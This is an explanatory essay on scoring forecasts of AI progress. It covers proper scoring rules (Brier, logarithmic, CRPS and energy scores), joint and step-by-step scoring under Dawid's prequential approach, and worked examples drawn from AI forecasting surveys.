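# Scoring joint and sequential forecasts of AI development

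## Joint forecasts and proper scores: the basics and one example

A forecast of AI development usually gives a probability for an event or a probability distribution over a quantity. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number, which lets people compare forecasters. Meteorologists first developed such rules to check weather forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. The familiar rules score one question at a time. But questions about AI tend to come in sets, and a forecaster who is wrong about the general pace of progress will probably get many of the answers wrong together. Adding up the separate scores leaves out how the forecaster expects the answers to be related.

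### What AI forecasters predict

The AI Digest project's survey on 2025 is a fair sample. It drew 421 forecasters, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Four yes-or-no questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in areas such as cybersecurity. Another question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for which the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will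 progress in 2026* announced a second edition with much the same mix of questions.

Other surveys ask for dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete at the same success rate by the end of 2026, and the median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. The two forecasts are clearly related, since the first is the date when AI reaches a set task length and the second is the length it reaches by a set date.

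A milestone here means any such event or measured level. Cheaper computing, better training methods and more investment bring many AI milestones closer at once. Such a shared cause is called a common driver, and the general pace of progress is the obvious candidate.

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the figure was still 0.68. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models like people taking a battery of mental tests and found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component of variation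 in benchmark results and a second of only borderline significance.

These correlations are weaker evidence for forecasters than they look. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank alike on almost any benchmark, because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Forecasters already know that scores rise over time. They need to know whether a year that beats expectations on one milestone tends to beat them on the others.

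The record of past forecasts gives more direct evidence on whether a common driver affects different measures of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. He had expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He had expected 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, but models reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters he reviewed also underestimated progress on software task length and mathematics, as one mistaken view of the pace would lead them to do. But his own revenue forecast may have been too high, and he correctly predicted that large effects on employment and GDP would not appear yet. The 2025 survey also missed in both directions. Its median was seven points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing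 real software bugs, and twenty points too low on Cybench. A common driver is therefore well supported, but not one that settles every question.

### Marginal, joint and conditional forecasts

For two yes-or-no milestones, A and B, the marginal forecasts are the probability of A and the probability of B, each taken alone. The joint forecast gives a probability for each combination: both occur, only A, only B, or neither. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lays out the same four combinations for an election and the state of the economy.

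The joint forecast determines the marginals, since the probability of A is the probability of "both" plus the probability of "only A", but the marginals don't determine the joint forecast. If A and B each have probability 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 (exactly one of them always occurs) to 0.5 (they always occur or fail together). Dependence is how the outcomes of different milestones are related, which the marginals don't specify.

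A conditional forecast is the probability of one milestone given that another does or does not occur. It follows from the joint forecast by division:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If milestones A and B each have a probability of 0.5, and the probability that both happen is 0.4, then the probability of B given A is 0.8. If the probability that both happen is instead 0.25, the probability of B given A is 0.5, the same as B's marginal probability, so the milestones are independent. A high conditional probability does not necessarily mean that A causes B, because both may have a common cause.

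Few question sets ask for joint forecasts, largely because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Three yes-or-no milestones have eight combinations and ten have 1,024. Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask human forecasters about that many branches, but not AI ones. Joint forecasts are often neglected in other fields too. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) complain that people who forecast a quantity several steps ahead usually report and evaluate each step separately, although the separate distributions do not determine the joint one. Ziel and Berk attribute this to a lack of suitable scores.

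### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities $Q$ but is free to report any others, $P$. Write $S(P, y)$ for the penalty when the report is $P$ and the outcome is $y$, and $S(P, Q)$ for the average penalty the forecaster expects, given the belief $Q$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a scoring rule as proper if

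$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and as strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under a proper rule, no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a worse one. Lower is better in this convention. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign, as do many forecasting websites, so it pays to check before comparing numbers.

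It is easy to write a scoring rule that looks reasonable but fails this test. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting platform Metaculus takes the rule "your score is the probability you gave to what happened" and applies it to a fair die. Expressed as a penalty, the score is one minus that probability. Someone who honestly reports a 1/6 chance of rolling a six expects a penalty of about 0.28. Reporting 5% lowers the expected penalty to 0.20, and reporting zero lowers it to 0.17, so the rule rewards people for exaggerating how unlikely a six is.

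The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, avoids this. For a yes-or-no milestone with forecast $p$ and outcome $y$, coded 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, it is

$$\text{Brier}(p, y) = (p - y)^2.$$

The median forecaster in the 2025 survey gave 60% to OpenAI raising its cybersecurity risk rating. OpenAI did, so the score is $(0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. (Brier's version for several categories sums the squared error over all of them, which for a yes-or-no question doubles every score and changes no ranking.) To see why honesty is the best policy, let the forecaster believe the probability is $q$ and report $p$. The expected score is

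$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at $p = q$. Someone who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 therefore increases their average penalty by 0.04.

The logarithmic score goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, or of the probability density if the outcome is a continuous number:

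$$\text{Log}(P, y) = -\ln p(y).$$

The logarithmic score for the same 60% forecast is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. This score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes overconfidence differently. Reporting 0.9 while believing 0.7 now worsens the score by 0.15 on average. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong. Assigning zero probability to something that then happens results in an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1. Metaculus avoids this by keeping yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

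OpenAI raised its rating in three of the four risk areas in the survey and abolished the fourth, which makes a small worked case.

| Risk area | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | yes | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | yes | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Always answering 50%, per question | 50% | either | 0.25 | 0.69 |

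The medians average 0.26 on the Brier score and 0.72 on the logarithmic score, slightly worse than answering 50% on every question. Three questions about one company's ratings in one year provide little evidence of forecasting skill, especially if the same advances drove all three results.

For benchmark levels and revenues the forecast is a whole distribution over a number, and the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which James Matheson and Robert Winkler introduced in 1976. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the number comes out at $x$ or below, and let $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ be 1 if the actual value $y$ did so and 0 otherwise. Then

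$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The integral has a simple reading, which Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, spell out. Pick a threshold, ask whether the number will exceed it, and take the Brier score of the answer. The CRPS adds up those Brier scores over all thresholds. It is strictly proper for any forecast with a finite mean.

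On the revenue question, a forecaster who had named $16 billion with certainty would have a CRPS of 14.4 (in billions of dollars). This equals the absolute error, because two draws from a certain forecast never differ. Another forecaster might have given equal chances to $16 billion and $32 billion. The average distance from a draw to the outcome of $30.4 billion is then $(14.4 + 1.6)/2 = 8$. Two draws differ by 16 half the time, or by 8 on average, so the second term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 = 4$ and the score is $8 - 4 = 4$.

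Spreading probability more widely can make a forecast's score worse. Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula for the score of a bell-shaped (normal) forecast. By that formula, a forecast centred exactly on the outcome scores about 0.23 times its standard deviation, so a wider forecast with the same centre scores worse.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the logarithmic score or the CRPS. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that nothing else should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists objected that a forecaster who put most of the probability close to the true value deserves more credit than one who put it far away, and the CRPS gives that credit. The atmospheric scientists seem to have the better case for benchmark scores, where 80% and 81% are practically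 the same result. The choice can matter even with a lot of data, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, two strictly proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently no matter how many outcomes are observed.

### Three milestones and two forecasters

A small invented example shows what all of these scores miss when people apply them one question at a time. There are three yes-or-no milestones, and the world is either fast or slow, with probability 0.5 each. Each milestone occurs with probability 0.9 in a fast world and 0.1 in a slow one. The milestones are independent given the world's speed, so they are dependent overall only because that speed is unknown.

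Each milestone taken alone is a coin flip:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

The probability that all three occur is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 0.365,$$

and by symmetry the probability that none occurs is also 0.365. That leaves six mixed patterns. For the one in which the first two milestones occur and the third does not, the probability is

$$0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) + 0.5 \times (0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.0405 + 0.0045 = 0.045,$$

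and the other five come out the same. The eight probabilities sum to $2 \times 0.365 + 6 \times 0.045 = 1$. Two given milestones both occur with probability $0.365 + 0.045 = 0.41$, so news that one has occurred lifts the probability of another from 0.5 to $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$.

Suppose the common-driver forecaster reports exactly these probabilities, and they are correct. The independence forecaster agrees that each milestone has a probability of 0.5 but treats the three as separate coin flips, which gives every pattern a probability of $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

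| Outcome | Common-driver forecaster | Independence forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three occur | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Each of the six mixed patterns | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| None occurs | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Any mixed pattern at all | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The independence forecaster gives a mixed result a probability of three in four, but the true probability is about one in four. The forecaster also puts the chance of all three milestones arriving at about a third of its true value, which would mislead anyone preparing for that outcome.

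When the two are scored question by question, both get a Brier score of 0.25 on every milestone, whether or not it occurs, because both gave it a probability of 0.5. That adds up to 0.75 for the set. Their logarithmic scores are also equal, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per milestone and 2.08 for the set. They tie in all eight possible outcomes, not just on average, so scoring more sets of the same kind would only produce more ties.

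The two forecasters also get identical total Brier scores when the marginals differ from 0.5, the one forecast that earns the same score whatever happens. If the fast world has a probability of 0.7, each milestone has a marginal probability of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. The probability of all three is then 0.51, but a forecaster who multiplies the marginals together gets 0.29. Both forecasters' total Brier score is $3 \times 0.34^2 = 0.35$ if all three milestones occur and $3 \times 0.66^2 = 1.31$ if none does.

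The reason is visible in the form of the total. With marginal forecasts $P_1, \dots, P_n$, outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and any fixed weights $w_i$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, S(P_i, y_i).$$

Scoring each question separately uses only the marginals of a joint forecast. The same is true of applying the CRPS to each of a set of benchmark levels or revenues. Weighting the questions doesn't change this. Metaculus changes the weight of a tournament question that is highly correlated with others, which affects how much the question counts, but two people who gave the same answer to it still get the same score on it.

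Ziel and Berk make the general point that a weighted sum of marginal scores can identify the right marginals but not the correlation structure. They also call such a sum strictly proper when its parts are strictly proper, but this is true only when it is used to score the list of marginals. As a score for the joint forecast, the sum is proper but not strictly proper, because the independence forecaster's wrong report scores exactly as well as the right one.

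The same limitation applies when people judge forecasts of AI as a whole. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks many partly correlated predictions from the scenario AI 2027 against events, and a tally of separate hits and misses would not test that correlation. A score can distinguish the common-driver forecaster from the independence forecaster only if it uses several outcomes at once. The joint logarithmic score uses the probability of the whole pattern of outcomes, and the energy and variogram scores use distances and differences between quantities.

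## Scoring a sequence step by step with the logarithmic score

The joint logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole pattern of outcomes. In the three-milestone example, the two forecasters tied when each question was scored separately. If all three milestones occur, the common-driver forecaster, who gave that pattern a probability of 0.365, has a joint score of $-\ln 0.365 = 1.008$. The independence forecaster gave it 0.125 and scores 2.079.

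Scoring the milestones one at a time gives the same totals, provided that each forecast takes account of the outcomes that came before it. Forecasters therefore don't have to write down all eight probabilities.

### The chain rule

Rearranging the formula for a conditional probability gives $P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$ as the probability of A and B together. Applying this again for each further milestone gives, for outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

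$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = P(y_1)\, P(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$-\ln P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The left side is the joint logarithmic score. Each term on the right is the logarithmic score of a forecast of one outcome, given the earlier outcomes. The equation holds for any joint forecast, however the outcomes depend on one another.

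When all three milestones occur, the common-driver forecaster starts at 0.5 and scores 0.693 on the first. That outcome raises the probability of a fast world from 0.5 to 0.9, so the forecast for the second milestone is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which scores 0.198. The second milestone raises the probability of a fast world to 0.988, so the forecast for the third is 0.89, which scores 0.116. The three unrounded scores add up to 1.008. The independence forecaster doesn't update on earlier outcomes, so it stays at 0.5 and scores 0.693 on each milestone.

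McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* interprets the score as the amount of information a forecaster still had to gain from the outcome. On this interpretation, the common-driver forecaster got most of that information from the first milestone and was little surprised by the other two.

The common-driver forecaster does worse when the milestones split. Each mixed pattern had a probability of only 0.045 in that forecast.

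| Outcome | True probability | Common-driver forecaster | Independence forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three occur, or none does | 0.73 | 1.008 | 2.079 |
| Any mixed pattern | 0.27 | 3.101 | 2.079 |
| Average | | 1.573 | 2.079 |

The correct forecast scores better by 0.506 on average, but it scores worse in about one set out of four. A single set of three milestones is therefore weak evidence about who is right about dependence.

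The difference between two forecasters' joint logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If all three milestones occur, the ratio is $0.365/0.125 = 2.92$, and an observer who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give the common-driver forecaster about 75% of the weight. After a mixed pattern, the ratio is 2.78 in favor of the other forecaster. Bickel (2007) points out in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that no other proper score agrees with this way of reweighting experts.

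### Dawid's prequential approach

In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), the statistician Philip Dawid set out a general method for judging forecasters by their successive forecasts. He called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he credits meteorologists, including Allan Murphy, with much of the groundwork and says he found their ideas more sensible than what statisticians were doing.

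The forecaster predicts one outcome at a time, seeing each outcome before forecasting the next. At the end, someone compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Dawid stresses in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that the forecasts may come from a detailed model or from no system at all, since only their performance matters. Under his weak prequential principle, the assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and on what happened, not on what the forecaster would have said had events gone differently.

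The principle excludes scores that depend on what a forecaster would have said had events gone differently, as the three-milestone example shows. If every milestone occurs, the common-driver forecaster issues 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89. A rival could issue the same three numbers but would have stayed at 0.5 for the second milestone if the first had failed, where the common-driver forecaster would have dropped to 0.18. The rival's marginal forecast for the second milestone is $0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.66$, against 0.5 for the common-driver forecaster. Their step-by-step scores are still identical because they issued the same forecasts. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, use the same reasoning to show that a test comparing outcomes with marginal probabilities breaks the principle, because the forecasts issued along the way do not determine the marginals.

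Scoring a survey question by question is still legitimate, because people who answer a whole survey at the start do issue their marginal forecasts. The principle is also loose, and Dawid said in the 2023 conversation that he was as confused about it as when he introduced it and doubted that it had influenced what many people do. The principle is useful here because it lets a scorer test a forecaster's view of how events depend on each other without asking for a full table of joint probabilities.

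Forecasters can commit to all their conditional probabilities in advance, or they can issue each new forecast after the previous milestone resolves. If they wait, they will have read other news in the meantime. Their total score then also reflects how well they kept up with that news, and it may not match the score of any joint forecast they held at the start. Advance commitment is therefore a better way to test forecasters' views on how the milestones depend on each other.

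The method also works with proper scores other than the logarithmic one. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, note that adding up any proper score over the steps gives a proper score for the whole sequence, which is strictly proper if every step's score is. This is because the honest conditional forecast has the best expected score at each step, whatever has happened so far, so honest forecasts also have the best expected total score.

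The Brier score could not distinguish the two forecasters by their marginals, but it can by their step forecasts. Averaged over the three milestones, the common-driver forecaster scores 0.52 and the independence forecaster scores 0.75, where lower is better. The independence forecaster does worse because the later forecasts ignore the earlier outcomes, and detecting this does not require a logarithmic score.

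### One mistaken assumption, counted once or three times

A forecaster can be right about dependence and badly wrong about the pace of progress. For example, a slow-world forecaster might accept the example's milestone probabilities within each kind of world but give the fast world a probability of only 10%. The marginal forecast for each milestone is then $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. Now suppose all three milestones occur.

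| Milestone | Marginal forecast | Logarithmic score | Forecast given earlier outcomes | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18 | 1.715 | 0.18 | 1.715 |
| Second | 0.18 | 1.715 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Third | 0.18 | 1.715 | 0.82 | 0.198 |
| Total | | 5.144 | | 2.606 |

The first milestone surprises this forecaster and raises their probability of a fast world from 10% to 50%. The common-driver forecaster started at 50%, so this forecaster's remaining scores, 0.693 and 0.198, match the common-driver forecaster's scores on the first two milestones. The joint score penalizes the mistaken assumption heavily at the first milestone, and afterwards only for the error that remains after the update. Question-by-question scoring applies the full penalty three times.

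A different forecaster, who gave each milestone 18% and believed all three to be independent, would get a joint logarithmic score of $-\ln 0.18^3 = 5.144$. Adding up separate logarithmic scores therefore treats every forecaster as if they had claimed independence.

The sum is still a proper score for the marginals, however closely the outcomes are related, so the slow-world forecaster has no reason to report anything other than 18%. But it is a mistake to read the size of the total as a measure of the evidence against a forecaster.

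After all three milestones have occurred, the question-by-question totals of the slow-world and common-driver forecasters differ by 3.07. Read as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, that difference would mean odds of 21 to 1 in favour of the common-driver forecaster. Their joint scores differ by 1.60, which gives odds of 4.9 to 1.

The smaller figure is right because the two forecasters disagree only about the probability of a fast world, which one puts at 50% and the other at 10%. Even knowing for certain that the world is fast would favour the common-driver forecaster by only $0.5/0.1 = 5$ to 1, and the milestones can't favour that forecaster by more. If ten such milestones all occur, the question-by-question odds reach about 27,000 to 1, while the joint odds remain at 5 to 1.

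More milestones help distinguish the common-driver forecaster from the independence forecaster. Dawid and Musio show that, under certain conditions, the correct forecaster eventually has the lower total with probability 1. One condition that helps guarantee this is that the two forecasts contradict each other completely over an infinite run. The common-driver and independence forecasts do, because the first implies that either about 90% or about 10% of milestones will occur, and the second implies that about half will. The slow-world and common-driver forecasts don't, because both imply about 90% or about 10% and differ only in the probability they give to each. After enough milestones, these two forecasts become practically the same, and further outcomes from the same world cannot separate them.

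The slow-world case also shows a limit of the joint score, which combines errors in the marginals and errors about dependence in one number. If the common-driver forecast is correct, the slow-world forecaster, with poor marginals but a sound view of dependence, averages 2.014 on the joint logarithmic score. That is slightly better than the 2.079 of the independence forecaster, which has perfect marginals but a poor view of dependence. Scored question by question, the independence forecaster still averages 2.079, while the slow-world forecaster does much worse at 2.870. It therefore makes sense to publish the question-by-question total next to the joint score.

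### The order of the steps

The chain rule works in any order. A scorer could take the milestones by date or alphabetically, and the product of the conditional probabilities would still be the probability of the whole pattern, though the scores of the individual steps would depend on the order. Suppose milestones A and B occur and C does not. The common-driver forecaster then scores as follows.

| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Logarithmic total | Brier total |
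|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.693 | 0.198 | 2.210 | 3.101 | 1.07 |
| A, C, B | 0.693 | 1.715 | 0.693 | 3.101 | 1.17 |
| C, A, B | 0.693 | 1.715 | 0.693 | 3.101 | 1.17 |

If C comes last, it looks like the forecaster's biggest mistake, because two successes had made a third seem very likely. If C comes first, its failure adds no more penalty than a lost coin toss, and most of the penalty falls on A. The surprise was the combination of outcomes, and the order determines how the penalty is divided among the milestones, so the step scores don't show that someone is bad at forecasting C in particular.

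The last column shows that the Brier total depends on the scoring order, while the logarithmic total does not. Two organisers using the Brier score could therefore give the same person different totals for the same forecast and the same events, so an organiser would have to fix the order before any milestone resolves. Dawid and Musio similarly observe that regrouping the data typically affects comparisons based on the Hyvärinen score, which uses the slope and curvature of a density, but never those based on the logarithmic score.

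### Objections to the logarithmic score

The infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an outcome that occurs has drawn complaints since the 1960s. Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who studied the rule for marking exams in 1966, thought the penalty made it unusable in practice. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that it turned a wrong zero into "an unforgivable sin". McCutcheon finds the penalty reasonable, since a person who really held a zero probability would accept, and lose, any number of bets against the outcome. He adds that the penalty is bearable for any probability above zero. Even an outcome given one chance in a trillion incurs a penalty of about 40 bits, or 27.6 in natural logarithms.

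That reply works well for single questions, where a zero is usually careless. Zeros are much easier to assign by accident in joint forecasts. Someone who simulates ten milestones 1,000 times and counts the results gives at least 24 of the 1,024 possible patterns a probability of zero, even if they think none of them is impossible. Forecasters can fix this before submitting by multiplying every probability by 0.99 and spreading the remaining 1% evenly over all patterns. The worst possible score is then 11.5, and no score gets worse by more than 0.01. If the organiser makes this adjustment after submission instead, the score is no longer quite proper, because forecasters gain by reporting slightly more extreme probabilities to cancel it.

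Selten made a related complaint about probabilities that are tiny but not zero. He called a scoring rule hypersensitive if arbitrarily close forecasts can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in expected score, as they can under the logarithmic score. He argued that nobody has good grounds for choosing $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$, although the choice could decide a comparison between two theories. McCutcheon answers with a coin toss that has a third possible result, "other", which covers cases such as the coin landing on its edge. On average, it hardly matters how small a probability someone gives to "other", because that result almost never happens.

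The averages support McCutcheon. If an event has a true probability of 0.001, a forecaster would have to give it a probability below $10^{-437}$ for the expected loss to reach 1. But AI development will happen only once, so averages are less reassuring. If the unlikely event occurs, a forecaster who gave it $10^{-10}$ scores 11.5 worse than one who gave it $10^{-5}$, enough to outweigh their results on a dozen ordinary questions.

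Joint forecasts of many milestones are less exposed to this problem than their small probabilities suggest. The chain rule splits a joint probability into a series of conditional probabilities, one for each milestone. A pattern of twenty milestones has a probability of about one in a million if each conditional probability is one half, and a forecaster can judge probabilities of that size well. The score becomes very sensitive only when one of the conditional forecasts is close to zero, so those are the forecasts to check.

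Another dispute is over whether a score should depend only on the probability of the pattern that occurred, as the logarithmic score does, and ignore how the forecaster divided the rest. Shuford and colleagues proved that, with more than two possible outcomes, no other differentiable proper score has this property, and McCutcheon shows that the result holds even without assuming differentiability. He defends the property with a thought experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but Amy gives the die a one-in-three chance of showing a six and Beatrice gives it one in two. The coin lands heads. Their logarithmic scores are equal, but the Brier score over the three outcomes (heads, tails with a six, tails without one) is 0.14 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice. Lower is better, so Beatrice wins because of her forecast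 for a die that wasn't rolled.

This argument is strong for joint forecasts of yes-or-no milestones, because they contain many conditional probabilities that are never tested against outcomes. It is weaker for forecasts of quantities such as benchmark results, where the atmospheric scientists' objection applies.

The choice of scoring rule may not change many rankings. Bickel compared the logarithmic, quadratic (Brier) and spherical scores, all strictly proper, using exams in which 1,030 Stanford students gave probabilities to four possible answers per question. Over a whole exam of 15 questions, the rank correlations between the three scores were at least 0.99. In his simulations of single questions with ten forecasters, the rank correlation between the logarithmic and quadratic scores fell from 0.96 with four possible answers to 0.93 with eight, the number of possible patterns for three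 milestones. The choice probably matters more for larger joint forecasts than for exams.

The most serious practical difficulty is that the joint score needs an explicit joint probability, which published forecasts seldom include and no later analysis can recover. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of three areas were 60%, 30% and 65%, and it raised all three. Those marginals allow any joint probability from 0 to 0.30, so the joint logarithmic score could have been anything from 1.20 upwards. A forecaster who believed the three events were independent would have scored 2.15.

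For quantities such as revenue or benchmark results, the score requires a joint probability density, but many forecasting methods produce only simulated outcomes. An analyst can estimate a density from the simulations, but Ziel and Berk warn that these estimates get worse as the number of quantities grows and depend heavily on the estimation method. A smaller problem is that the score depends on the units. Measuring revenue in millions of dollars instead of billions adds 6.9 to everyone's score, so only differences between forecasters' scores are meaningful. Also, if a benchmark reports whole percentages, a forecaster can get an extremely good score by placing very thin spikes of density on the whole numbers. Asking for the probability of each reported value instead prevents this.

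When a forecast's density is available, there is a strong case for scoring the forecast with it. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, recall a classical result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson that the likelihood is the best tool for telling a wrong distribution from the right one. The result covers a choice between two fully specified forecasts, one of which is correct, but real forecasters are usually all somewhat wrong. Marcotte and colleagues also note that the likelihood can't be calculated efficiently for many models, which is why people who forecast several quantities at once have turned to other proper scores.

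## Multivariate scores from meteorology

Weather services forecast by running a computer model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run produces one possible course of the weather, and the differences between runs show how uncertain the forecast is. The set of runs, which meteorologists call an ensemble, is a joint forecast, because a run that is hot in one city tends to be hot in nearby cities too. But an ensemble has no probability density, which the joint logarithmic score requires.

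When Scheuerer and Hamill wrote *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015), few scores could evaluate forecasts of several quantities at once, and many of those required a probability density. Ziel and Berk report that ensembles have become the standard way to describe joint forecasts from sophisticated models because such models seldom provide a density. Simulations of AI progress seldom provide one either.

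### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery proposed the energy score as an extension of the CRPS to several quantities. It needs only draws from the forecast and a way of measuring distance:

$$\text{ES}(P, y) = E\lVert X - y \rVert^{\beta} - \tfrac{1}{2} E\lVert X - X' \rVert^{\beta}.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $P$, $y$ is the outcome, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is straight-line distance. The exponent $\beta$ lies between 0 and 2, and most people use 1. When the forecast covers a single quantity and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the CRPS.

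The first term rewards draws that lie close to what happened. The second gives credit for spread; without it, forecasters could score better by misreporting their probabilities. In the three-milestone example, someone who reports the correct probabilities has draws that lie 1.017 from the outcome on average. Reporting that all three milestones are certain to occur would reduce that distance to 0.958. With the second term included, the expected score of the honest report improves to 0.509, while that of the falsely certain report stays at 0.958.

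The common-driver forecaster's score of 0.509 comes from treating the eight patterns of outcomes as the corners of a cube with sides of length 1. Patterns that differ in one milestone are 1 apart, those that differ in two are 1.414 apart, and opposite corners are 1.732 apart. If all three milestones occur, the forecaster has put probability 0.365 on the correct corner, 0.365 on the opposite one, a total of 0.135 on the three corners at distance 1, and a total of 0.135 on the three at distance 1.414. The average distance from the outcome is 0.9581, half the average distance between two draws from the forecast is 0.5085, and the score is the difference, 0.450. The score is the same if no milestones occur, and 0.668 if one or two do. Weighting these two scores by their true probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 gives 0.509. The independence forecaster spread the probability evenly over the corners,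 so the average distance is the same for every outcome and the score is always 0.561.

Dependence enters the score because straight-line distances don't add up milestone by milestone. At $\beta = 2$ the score uses squared distances, which do add up. The squared distance between two patterns is the number of milestones on which they differ, so the energy score becomes the total Brier score, which is 0.75 for both forecasters whatever happens. As $\beta$ approaches 0, every wrong pattern counts as equally far away and the score approaches half the Brier score over the eight patterns. The expected gap between the two forecasters is 0.077 in that limit, 0.052 at $\beta = 1$ and zero at $\beta = 2$. Ziel and Berk give another reason to choose a low exponent. The average distance may be infinite when a forecast has very long tails, as a forecast of AI revenue might.

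With $M$ draws $x_1, \dots, x_M$ from the forecast and $\beta = 1$, Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased estimate of the score:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert x_i - y \rVert - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert.$$

Weather studies often divide by $2M^2$ instead, as *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) does. That version treats the $M$ draws as the entire forecast, each with probability $1/M$. If the draws are only a sample from a larger forecast, the score is too high on average, and the fewer the draws, the larger the error. A common-driver forecaster who submitted ten random draws would score 0.559 on average, almost as bad as an independence forecaster who submitted thousands.

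The unbiased version removes this handicap but assumes the draws are random. With one quantity and two draws, it gives a perfect score of zero whenever the outcome falls between them. A forecaster who picks the draws by hand therefore has an incentive to put them very far apart. An organiser who accepts hand-written scenarios does better to divide by $2M^2$ and ask every forecaster for the same number of scenarios.

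The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of draws. Ziel and Berk used 16,384 draws for each forecast in one of their simulations, which makes about 134 million pairs. They compared each draw only with the next one, which is less precise but takes much less computation.

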